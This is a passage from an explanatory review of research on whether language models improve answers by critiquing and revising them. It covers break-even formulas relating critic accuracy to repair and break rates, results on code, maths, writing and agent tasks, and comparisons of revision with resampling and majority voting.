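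*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) found the same problem across seven models and three Python benchmarks. Self-Refine lowered accuracy in 16 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 8.1 points, and raised it in four. When the same models revised the same programs after seeing the results of running them, accuracy rose in 16 combinations and never fell. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), however, Self-Refine left the share of 105 LiveCodeBench tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved unchanged at 77%.

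In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured how often such repairs succeed. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a set of 800 programs written by people for programming contests, some correct and some not. In each round, the model had to fix the most important bug without running the code or seeing earlier versions.

Per round, the model broke 29.3% of correct versions in runs that began with a correct program and repaired only 2.3% of incorrect versions in runs that began with an incorrect one. These rates put the break-even base accuracy at about 7%, so the process would harm almost any useful programmer's work. When the model could rewrite the whole file, it broke 16.5% and repaired 10.1%, which raised the break-even to about 38%. Some runs ended with the model repeatedly making and undoing the same change.

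Code is much harder to check than a plan or a logical formula. A Blocksworld plan has one starting position and a short list of actions, so the critic can follow everything that happens. A program has to work on every permitted input, and reading it can rarely rule out a bug in some unusual case, so a model looking for a fault can nearly always find something suspicious. The wording of the request may encourage this. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) suggests that models may edit correct code because they tend to accept a request's premise, in this case that the code contains a defect.

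One experiment shows how much the instructions can matter. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, and it solved 156. When they then told it to check for errors and always write out the final function, it fixed four programs and broke 51. Without the instruction to write out the function, it fixed two and broke none. At the first prompt's rates of fixing and breaking programs, self-correction helps only if the model's base accuracy is below about 60%, and this model's was 95%.

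### Writing and other tasks without one right answer

Much of the early optimism about self-correction came from tasks that have no single right answer. *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al., 2023) tested self-correction with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, from writing dialogue to solving maths problems. People preferred the refined outputs, which also did better on automatic measures, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average.

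Improving a dull reply may be easier for a model than finding a mistake in a proof, because the model doesn't have to identify an answer as wrong and can improve the reply in many ways. But the result depends on how researchers measure quality. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, the readability score in the original Self-Refine experiments was the share of variables that GPT-4 rated as well named. The test didn't check whether the rewritten programs still worked. The unrefined baseline also used fewer model calls.

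The first prompt also affects whether self-correction helps here. With the original prompts for CommonGen, the passage-writing task, Huang and colleagues found that self-correction raised the share of required concepts included in GPT-3.5's text from 53.0% to 61.1%. With their clearer first prompt, self-correction lowered the share from 81.8% to 75.1%.

The same correction process could produce both results. Suppose it adds 35% of the missing concepts and drops 16% of those already present. Coverage would then rise by about eight points from a starting level of 53% and fall by about seven from 82%, with a break-even point of about 69%. Two scores aren't enough to prove that the rates were the same in both cases, but the results can be explained without assuming that the model became worse at revising.

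Prajapati and Mohite's maths results show that comparing self-correction with a direct answer can also overstate its benefit. Their two-call method scored 86.2% on GSM8K, compared with 75.0% for a direct answer. But the first call, which used a different prompt from the direct answer, had already scored 85.4%. The critique fixed five of the 500 answers and spoiled one, so it accounted for only 0.8 of the 11.2 points gained.

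Treating writing as a list of requirements lets us count what a revision adds and removes. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists to evaluate refinement because people often ask open-ended questions that have no single correct answer. However, a checklist only covers the qualities someone thought to include, so a revision can satisfy every item and still be worse to read.

### When the model rewrites almost everything

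Codenames is a word game with no single correct move. In the version Stav and colleagues used, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a guesser to three target words and away from three decoys. Each guessed target adds a point, and each guessed decoy subtracts one. The model then reviews its clue and either accepts or replaces it.

| Model | Clues changed | Score before | Score after | Average effect per changed clue |
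|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.889 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 85.0% | 1.198 | 1.289 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.2% | 0.950 | 1.030 | +0.10 |
| Mistral Large | 47.8% | 1.178 | 1.215 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.4% | 1.890 | 2.068 | +0.46 |

The models were told to keep good clues unchanged, but Haiku replaced nearly all of its clues, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning sign, but it isn't reliable by itself, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved. Gemini 3 Pro changed the fewest clues and gained by far the most per change, which suggests it was better at choosing which clues to replace or at finding better ones.

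### The threshold for choosing between two versions

When quality is a matter of degree, the critic must compare the old version with the new one and keep the better one. Self-correction helps only if the critic chooses correctly often enough.

Let G be the expected gain from good revisions, meaning the share of revisions that improve the work times their average improvement. Let L be the expected loss from bad revisions, calculated the same way. If the critic picks the better version with probability a, it collects a share a of the possible gains and suffers a share 1 − a of the possible losses. Compared with always keeping the old version, the average change in quality is:

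a·G − (1 − a)·L

This is positive when:

a/(1 − a) > L/G

Suppose 40% of revisions improve a text by half a point, 20% make it worse by three points, and the rest make no difference. Then G is 0.2 and L is 0.6, so the critic has to choose correctly more than 75% of the time. The threshold is this high, even though good revisions are twice as common as bad ones, because a bad revision lowers the score by six times as much as a good one raises it. This could happen if revision often improves the wording slightly but sometimes deletes an important fact.

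When answers are either right or wrong, G equals (1 − p)·r and L equals p·b, and the condition gives the same threshold a* as before. The new condition depends on the size of each change as well as its frequency.

If revisions do more good than harm on average, using the critic also has to beat accepting every revision, which requires a/(1 − a) > G/L. With G = 0.6 and L = 0.2, a critic that is right 60% of the time gains 0.28 points per text, but accepting every revision gains 0.40. The critic is most useful when gains and losses are about equal, because then any accuracy above 50% beats both keeping every original and accepting every revision.

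We can't calculate this threshold for Haiku in Codenames because the scores give only the difference between gains and losses, about −0.10 points per game. If, for example, good changes added 0.30 points per game and bad ones removed 0.40, a separate critic would have to pick the better clue more than 57% of the time to improve on the original clues.

The formula also assumes the critic is equally accurate whichever version is better. A critic that favours new versions might choose the revision 90% of the time when it is better and 70% of the time when it is worse. If good and bad revisions are equally common, this critic is right 60% of the time overall. Using it helps only if G is more than 78% of L. An unbiased critic with the same accuracy helps if G is more than 67% of L.

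A critic's accuracy also tends to vary with how much two drafts differ in quality. Frequent mistakes do little damage if they happen only when the drafts are nearly equal, but a few mistakes can do a lot of harm if the critic prefers a smoother draft that is missing a fact. Measures of accuracy should therefore weight each choice by the difference in quality between the drafts.

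## If the critique is right, does the revision follow?

Correcting an answer means detecting that it is wrong, locating the mistake and fixing it. Even if the critic detects every wrong answer, the model may repeat the same answer or give a different wrong one. When this happens often, the repair rate r is low.

### What a low repair rate does to the threshold

The table keeps the base accuracy (80%), critic and break rate of the 100-answer example and changes only the repair rate.

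| Repair rate | Flag precision needed | d/f needed | Change with the example's critic | Change with a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 27% | 1.5 | +5.0 points | +13.3 points |
| 25% | 50% | 4 | 0 | +5.0 points |
| 10% | 71% | 10 | −1.8 points | +2.0 points |
| 5% | 83% | 20 | −2.4 points | +1.0 point |

The critic that gained five points only breaks even when the repair rate is 25%, and below that it lowers accuracy. A perfect critic can't lower accuracy, but it gains only (1 − p)·r, which is very little if the model rarely fixes its errors.

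Hegde's experiment with Llama-2-7B shows how small that gain can be. He estimates that with a perfect critic flagging all 952 wrong answers, the model would have solved 117 more problems, raising its accuracy from 27.8% to about 37%.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) directly measured how often revision fixes or breaks an answer by telling chemistry models that their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The models fixed about 6% of their wrong answers and abandoned 22% to 32% of their right ones. At those rates, revision improves accuracy only if at least about four in five flagged answers are wrong. The models seem to have treated the message as an order to change the answer rather than as evidence about whether it was right.

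### Good feedback that doesn't produce a right answer

A critic that says only "wrong" gives a model very little information, so perhaps models need better feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with feedback close to the best a critic could give. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini acted as the critic and explained the mistake. The critic had access to the correct answer, all the earlier attempts and, for some benchmarks, a full worked solution. It wasn't allowed to reveal the answer, and software masked the answer if it appeared anyway.

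The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds. It never revised a right answer, so accuracy couldn't fall. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models. The nine benchmarks covered maths, science, general knowledge and long multiplication.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, the score a model would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, the four-option science questions.

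Detailed feedback helped a lot. When Llama 4 Maverick was told only that its answer was wrong, its final score was about 47% on AIME and 86% on GPQA. With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, it reached 73.3% and 96.5%.

Maverick's 86% on GPQA is lower than the 92.5% a model would reach if it got every question wrong at first and then guessed at random nine times. Jiang and colleagues found that models often returned to one or two options they had already tried. The Llama models ran at a temperature of zero, the setting with the least random variation, which probably encouraged repetition. Raising the temperature alone did little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped more, but still didn't reach the target.

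In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) similarly told models when their answers were wrong and compared their recovery with random guessing. Some models did better than chance and others did worse.

Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that Claude hadn't solved by the end. Its classifications matched those of human annotators on 96% of a sample.

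| Benchmark | Claude 3.7 version | Didn't use good feedback | Feedback was bad | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | Standard | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA | Standard | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | Standard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
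| AIME 2024 | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% |

So bad feedback explains up to about 30% of the remaining failures, and in most of the rest the model fails to use good feedback. The 100% figures come from only a few problems, since AIME 2024 has just 30.

Jiang and colleagues call the first category "feedback resistance", but the name implies that the model understood the correction and rejected it. In one of their examples, Llama 4 Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback hints that another crop came first and suggests reviewing the history, and Scout answers wheat again. A model without that knowledge can't review the history, although Scout could have tried one of the three other options.

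Neither the model's confidence, nor its familiarity with the subject, nor the length of the reasoning reliably predicted which answers it would fail to fix, so the cause remains unclear. Different models also got stuck on different questions. The three Llama models missed 29 GPQA questions between them, but only two of those were missed by all three, so when one model fails to fix an error, it may be worth trying another.

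### Does it help to know where the mistake is?

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) argue that the main obstacle is locating the mistake. They collected step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of artificial puzzle, and annotators marked the first mistaken step. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding that step, was right only 53% of the time.

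They then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. The software deleted the mistaken step and everything after it, sampled up to eight replacements until one differed from the original, and had the model finish the solution from there.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired | Repaired from a random location | Right answers spoiled | Break-even base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 68% |
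| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 87% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 76% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 73% |

Revising from the true error location clearly worked better than revising from a random one. Still, "can correct them" is generous, because on every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

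Giving a model the true location of a mistake can spoil a right answer, because the model may have reached that answer through faulty reasoning. An accurate critique of the reasoning is then a false alarm about the answer. This was common in logical deduction, where at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from solutions with a mistake in them. Tyen and colleagues point out that a model with 99% accuracy at tracking shuffled objects would fall to 92.8% at these rates.

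They also simulated less accurate critics. For most tasks, once the critic located mistakes correctly about 60% to 70% of the time, revision repaired a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. That is the break-even point for overall accuracy only if the model initially gets half its answers right.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* seems to contradict this. It tested three models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and concluded that all three became worse at correcting their errors when given hints about where the errors were, but its table shows this for only two of them.

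| Model | Wrong answers | Flagged as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

DeepSeek corrected eight errors with hints and five without, too small a difference to show that the hints helped. The drops for the other two models are much harder to attribute to chance.

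The results probably differ mainly because these hints were the models' own guesses. GPT-4 could locate only about half the mistakes in Tyen and colleagues' puzzles, so many of the hints here probably pointed to the wrong step. The revision method also differed. PaLM 2 no longer saw its mistaken step and had to try something else, whereas these models could see the whole faulty solution. The two results are compatible because a correct location helps, but a wrong guess can be worse than no hint.

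The detection rates, from 10% to 82%, are hard to interpret because the experiment covered only wrong answers. GPT-3.5 may be a good critic, or it may call most solutions wrong. Haiku was able to correct more errors than it flagged because a separate prompt asked it to check and correct every wrong answer, regardless of its earlier verdict.

Knowing where the first error is also helps only if the steps before it are worth keeping. Hegde estimates that at most 16% of Llama-2-7B's wrong solutions had a correct beginning before the first error. To fix the others, the model would have to solve the problem again, since they either went wrong at the first step or contained no false equation, usually because the model had chosen the wrong calculation.

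### Newer models on longer tasks

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the three steps for agents that operate a desktop computer. Each agent took over one of its own failed attempts, up to 25 steps after the decisive mistake. It received either no hint, a warning of an earlier error, or the error's exact step, application and type.

| Agent | No hint | Told there was an error | Told where and what it was |
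|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |

The figures give the share of attempts that the agent rescued completely. Providing the error's location raised that share about twice as much as the warning did, which supports Tyen and colleagues, but all three agents still failed more than half the time.

Which hint helped depended on the type of mistake. When agents took over immediately after the error, they recovered from the same number of slips, such as misclicks, with or without hints. A warning mostly helped with misread information, and telling agents where the error was mostly helped with bad plans, which no agent repaired unaided.

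Software repair looks similar. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Localization*, gave three repair systems the files and lines that the real fix had changed, and each still solved fewer than half of 300 problems.

Some errors may be impossible to undo, so *SecondChance* (2026) looked separately at 57 points in agents' work where a fix was known to exist. With a plan, the best of 12 models completed 54% of the recoveries on two of the benchmarks, and six models completed fewer than 10%. Without a plan, nine of the 12 corrected nothing.

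### When the critique supplies the missing fact

Repair is much easier if the critic supplies the correct information. Polat and colleagues' chemistry checker looked up the true value in a database and gave it to the model, which then repaired 80% to 97% of the flagged errors. The bottleneck there was detection, as the checker caught only 19% of errors for formation energies, a measure of a material's stability.

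They therefore added a second check, based on whether the model gave consistent answers when asked repeatedly. Detection rose to about 95% where the software could extract a value, but accuracy didn't improve. One reason was that the new flags didn't include the correct value, so the model had nothing to replace its answer with.

A model criticising itself is usually in that second position, except on tasks like the satisfiability problems, where checking an answer gives the model new information.

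### Changed answers that are still wrong

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied answers that models changed while reviewing their own work or after reading other models' answers in a debate. Across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong. They predict that extra rounds or extra models can't raise accuracy as long as most changes produce wrong answers.

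Accuracy can rise even when most of a model's changed answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. If a model changes ten wrong answers and seven are still wrong, it has gained three correct answers. In the paper's debates on AIME problems, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong afterward, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

The figure would show harm if many of the changed answers had originally been right. Nilayam and colleagues say that under 2% of all changes were of this kind, but their own results rule this out. In debates on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B made 426 changes, and 27 of them ended in a right answer. If only 2% of the changes, about eight, had replaced a right answer with a wrong one, accuracy would have risen slightly. Instead, it fell nine points, from 42% to 33%.

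When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own GPQA answers, its repairs were fairly good, but false alarms lowered its accuracy by two points. It changed 126 answers, 43 of them from wrong to right. Since its accuracy still fell, it must have changed about 43 or more right answers to wrong ones, at least a third of all its changes. At most 40 changes then replaced one wrong answer with another, so it repaired more than half of the wrong answers it changed.

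When a task has several requirements, wrong-to-wrong changes can also hide progress and damage. *Seq@K* (2026) found that revisions that addressed all the feedback often still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. A right-or-wrong score marks both attempts wrong, even though the user now has a different problem.

### Are stronger models' errors harder to repair?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* bases its "Error Depth Hypothesis" on the finding that DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models tested, corrected the smallest share of its errors, five out of 30. At GPT-3.5's rate it would have corrected eight, so the difference could easily be chance.

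The paper also reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. The rest were mistakes of logic or interpretation. But each model classified its own errors, which is a doubtful method because the models often can't find their errors in the first place. DeepSeek's percentages (44, 33 and 22) also can't be based on all 30 of its errors, though they would fit a sample as small as nine.

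Other evidence doesn't show a simple trend. Llama-2-7B is much weaker than any of these models, yet two thirds of its wrong solutions contained no false equation, so a weak model can make mostly deep errors. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the three strongest agents rescued 31% to 42% of their failed attempts when told where the mistake was, compared with 2% to 9% for the three weakest. This experiment also doesn't isolate the ability to fix a mistake, because an agent had to finish the whole task afterward, and the weak agents seldom finish such tasks even from a fresh start.

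A weaker version of the hypothesis is more plausible, namely that the tasks a model fails tend to be harder for it than its average task. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a fresh start, but fixed only 42% of its failures when told what the mistake was. To test whether errors get deeper as models improve, researchers would need to have the same model revise errors that weak and strong models made on the same problems.

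Even if the hypothesis is false, a model whose accuracy rises from 80% to 95% while its break rate stays the same would have to raise its repair rate from 20% to 95% to keep the required d/f unchanged.

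## Is it better to revise, or to sample again and let the critic choose?

A developer can use the same critic without revision. The model keeps answering the question from scratch until the critic accepts an answer. Alternatively, the model writes a fixed number of answers and the system picks one that the critic accepts.

Sampling again instead of revising changes which of the critic's mistakes matter. If the critic rejects a right answer, the model only has to try again, and it may well find the right answer a second time. Accepting a wrong answer does more damage because it ends the search.

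### How accurate are the accepted answers?

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p. The critic accepts a share 1 − f of right answers and 1 − d of wrong ones, so:

accuracy of accepted answers = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

If p is 50%, f is 10% and d is 80%, the critic accepts 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones out of every 100 attempts, so 82% of the accepted answers are right. The critic accepts 55% of attempts, so the model needs 1.8 attempts on average to get an accepted answer.

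The resulting accuracy is above p whenever d exceeds f, the same condition as for a single fresh answer. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent result: the gain is p(1 − p)(d − f) divided by the share of attempts the critic accepts. For a given acceptance rate, the gain is proportional to the Youden index, d − f.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. More attempts make the critic more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right, so accuracy can't exceed 82% this way. Removing every false alarm would raise that limit only to 83%, while increasing the detection rate from 80% to 90% would raise it to 90%. For accuracy to reach 99%, the critic would have to catch 99.1% of errors. If many attempts are available, a developer should therefore make the critic stricter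 than it should be for revising an accurate model's answers, where false alarms are the main danger.

### Hard questions lower the ceiling

The formula applies to one question, or to many equally hard ones. Suppose the model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 50%, and 82% of the first-attempt answers that the critic accepts are still right. But if the model keeps trying until the critic accepts an answer to every question, it gets 98% of the easy questions right and only 33% of the hard ones, or about 65% overall.

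Real questions vary this much in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B averages a 27% success rate per attempt on a sample of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would include a right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling in 2024 on HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the critic and much larger test sets to check which accepted programs were correct. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because GPT-4o's programs were correct more often than the programs the critic accepted from the weaker models.

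They then gave each right program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and scored zero if nothing passed. When the penalty was four times the value of a right program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. Across their experiments, the best number was often below ten, even though making more attempts carried no penalty, and it fell to zero when the penalty for wrong programs was high enough.

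Their simple model of Llama 3.1 8B shows why. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests catch 75% of wrong programs and never reject a correct one. From these values we can calculate what each attempt adds, as a share of all tasks.

| Attempt | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Right programs per wrong one |
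|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |

Most tasks that reach a third attempt are hard, so a program that the tests accept on that attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one, and if it does ten times as much, the system shouldn't attempt the task at all.

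The critic's detection rate also depends on which model's answers it checks. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The accepted programs from GPT-4o can still be right more often, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong ones. But a developer who switches to a stronger model can't assume the detection rate will stay the same.

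### Small and large budgets

With a limited number of attempts, the critic may reject all of them. If that counts as a failure, Iyengar shows that the probability of submitting a right answer after N attempts is:

S_N = (a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here a is p(1 − f), the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and s is the chance that an attempt is accepted, whether right or wrong. The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that the critic accepts at least one attempt. In the example with an 82% ceiling, the success rate is 45% with one attempt, 65% with two, 74% with three and 80% with five.

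The critic therefore lowers accuracy from 50% to 45% when the model has one attempt. Iyengar found the same effect in coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. When agents had one attempt, submitting only the fixes that a language-model critic approved reduced their success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. For this benchmark, his planning method uses no critic for one attempt, a lenient critic for two, and a stricter one for four or more. A system that must give an answer can avoid the loss by submitting a rejected one when the critic approves none.

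Missed errors matter little when there are few attempts. S_N is at most N(1 − d) below what it would be if the critic caught every error, so with a detection rate of 99% and two attempts, missed errors lower it by at most two percentage points. With many attempts, the ceiling limits S_N.

The best way to use a budget therefore depends on its size. On MATH, with a budget that covers four Llama-3-8B answers, always using the strongest model is not an option because even one Llama-3-70B answer exceeds the budget. Three answers from the smaller model, each checked by a simulated critic, reach 36% accuracy. Iyengar's method decides how to allocate the budget after measuring the model and critic on a small labelled sample. It came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting, while each fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

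In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted answer also used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same success rate. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with writing N answers and submitting the one the critic scored highest. Stopping at the first accepted answer was more accurate for the same computation, although both methods approach the same accuracy as the budget grows. The paper also showed that results at small budgets generally can't be used to predict that shared accuracy.

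### What the same money buys without revision

Revision uses model calls that could instead generate fresh answers. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) warns that counting only the programs a model writes overstates the benefit of repair, because it leaves out the feedback the model also has to write.

The simplest alternative is majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the system returns the most common answer, without a critic. Huang and colleagues compared it with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's GSM8K answers and revised their own. When both methods used nine answers, voting scored 88.2% and the debate 83.0%. With six, the scores were 85.3% and 83.2%. Voting over three answers scored 82.5%, so reading one another's answers improved the copies' accuracy very little.

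Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, which it usually wasn't on the puzzles that Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4. The table compares voting, fresh attempts checked by a sound verifier, and up to 15 rounds of revision in which the same verifier identified the first error.

| Task | Revision with the error named | Fresh attempts, up to 15 | Fresh attempts, up to 25 | Vote over 15 |
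|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 37% | 40% | 44% | 14% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 8% | 9% | 14% | 4% |
| Blocksworld | 87% | 68% | 72% | 42% |
| Game of 24 | 38% | 28% | 42% | 6% |

Sampling again kept most of the gain and needed much less input, because the prompt didn't accumulate earlier failures. The clear exception is Blocksworld, where knowing which action was illegal helped GPT-4 repair the plan. Without that detail, revision reached only 60%, less than sampling again.

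These comparisons count answers or rounds, which can differ a lot in length. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) counted every token (the word fragments that models write) and compared seven methods with majority voting using the same number of tokens. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on two maths benchmarks. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method did reliably worse, and all ten involved methods in which the model inspected its own output, though only two of these results remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind voting.

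Mirzaei also had the models choose the best of eight answers, and compared their choices with a majority vote over the same eight. For the smallest model, the vote scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two benchmarks. For the largest, the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Since both methods used the same answers, the smallest model's judgement must have been worse than counting how often each answer came up.

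### The case for refining

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) argues that extra samples mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning, so computation is better spent improving existing ones. The method puts each of eight answers through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, then takes a vote. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Vote over 8 answers | Best of 8, chosen by a trained scorer | Refine all 8, then vote |
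|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 23.3% | 24.9% |

Refinement has the highest average for every model, but it makes 104 model calls per question, compared with eight for voting. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they held the number of initial answers fixed, not the total computation. The critique also contributed little to the largest gain. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and reached 55.6% without the critique.

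Individual corrections were unreliable too, and for some models they ruined more answers than they fixed in some rounds. Much of this damage did not show in the final vote. In one published example, five of the eight attempts ended with the right angle, 28 degrees. Another attempt was right after the second and third rounds but went wrong in the fourth, where the critique missed the new mistake.

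Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), much the same group, then compared the two approaches at equal computation in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*. They use a less compute-intensive system that revises an answer until the revision reproduces it exactly, then starts a fresh one. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the largest budget, it matched voting on three of five maths benchmarks and trailed by up to 7.3 points on the other two. Revision improved the accuracy of individual attempts by 0.5 to 2.4 points, but used so much computation that the system collected only about a sixth as many votes.

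The new system is faster because it can check unchanged text in parallel instead of writing it out again. On a sample of MATH500 problems, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting, at the same accuracy. But when both methods had the same time limit, voting reached the same accuracy with less than half the computation.

Revision does better when the critic supplies useful information. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave models the error from each failed program and compared up to five repair attempts with five fresh programs. Repair did at least as well for three of the four models and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. In *RubricRefine* (2026), which tests code that calls external tools, one round of repair guided by a detailed checklist improved results more than generating four extra programs and scoring them with the same checklist.

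Smaller models may not be able to use that information. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that fresh attempts beat repair for Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training can help. *SVR* (2026) trained a model to check and refine its own answers, and the model beat a vote over five answers by 3.4 points while using nearly the same number of tokens.

### Which use of the critic is better?

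For one flagged answer, the choice depends on whether revision is more likely than a fresh attempt to end with the right answer. Let r₀ be the share of initially wrong answers that a fresh attempt gets right. If the critic's d and f are the same on every question, replacing flagged answers with fresh ones raises accuracy by (1 − p)·r₀·(d − f). Revision is better when:

(1 − p)·d·r − p·f·b > (1 − p)·r₀·(d − f)

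The table applies this to the critic in the 100-answer example, with p at 80%, d at 60% and f at 15%.

| Repair rate (r) | Break rate (b) | Change from revising once | A fresh answer is better if r₀ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 25% | +5.0 points | above 56% |
| 67% | 75% | −1.0 point | any value |
| 25% | 25% | 0 | above 0% |
| 90% | 5% | +10.2 points | never |

A developer can estimate r₀ by having the model answer a set of questions twice and taking the questions it got wrong the first time. The fraction of these it gets right the second time is the estimate. It is often well below p, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be hard ones that it is likely to get wrong again.

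This problem remains even with more attempts. If the model in the example revises until the critic accepts an answer, it ends at 88.1%. Sampling new answers instead would take it to 89.5% if every question were equally hard. It would stay at 80% if it always solved the same 80 questions and never solved the others.

Revision is therefore better when r is well above r₀ and f times b is small, meaning that few right answers are both flagged and broken. This is most likely when the critique names the faulty step or supplies a missing fact. Fresh attempts are better when d is high but r is no higher than r₀, or when b is high. They still work with a high f if the budget allows for the extra attempts.

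If d is only slightly above f, sampling again helps little, and voting is usually a better use of the money, as long as the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If d is below f, choosing accepted answers makes the result worse. Revision could still help, but only if it fixes so many wrong answers and breaks so few right ones that the developer might as well revise every answer.

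## Does asking for several critiques help?

A developer can use the extra model calls to get several critiques of the same answer instead of sampling new answers, and revise the answer only if enough of the critiques are negative.

The idea that several critiques might help goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it for voters choosing between two options. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is more likely to be correct in a larger group, and that likelihood approaches 100% as the group grows. If a critic is 70% accurate on right and wrong answers alike, a majority of three independent critiques is correct 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of nine 90%.

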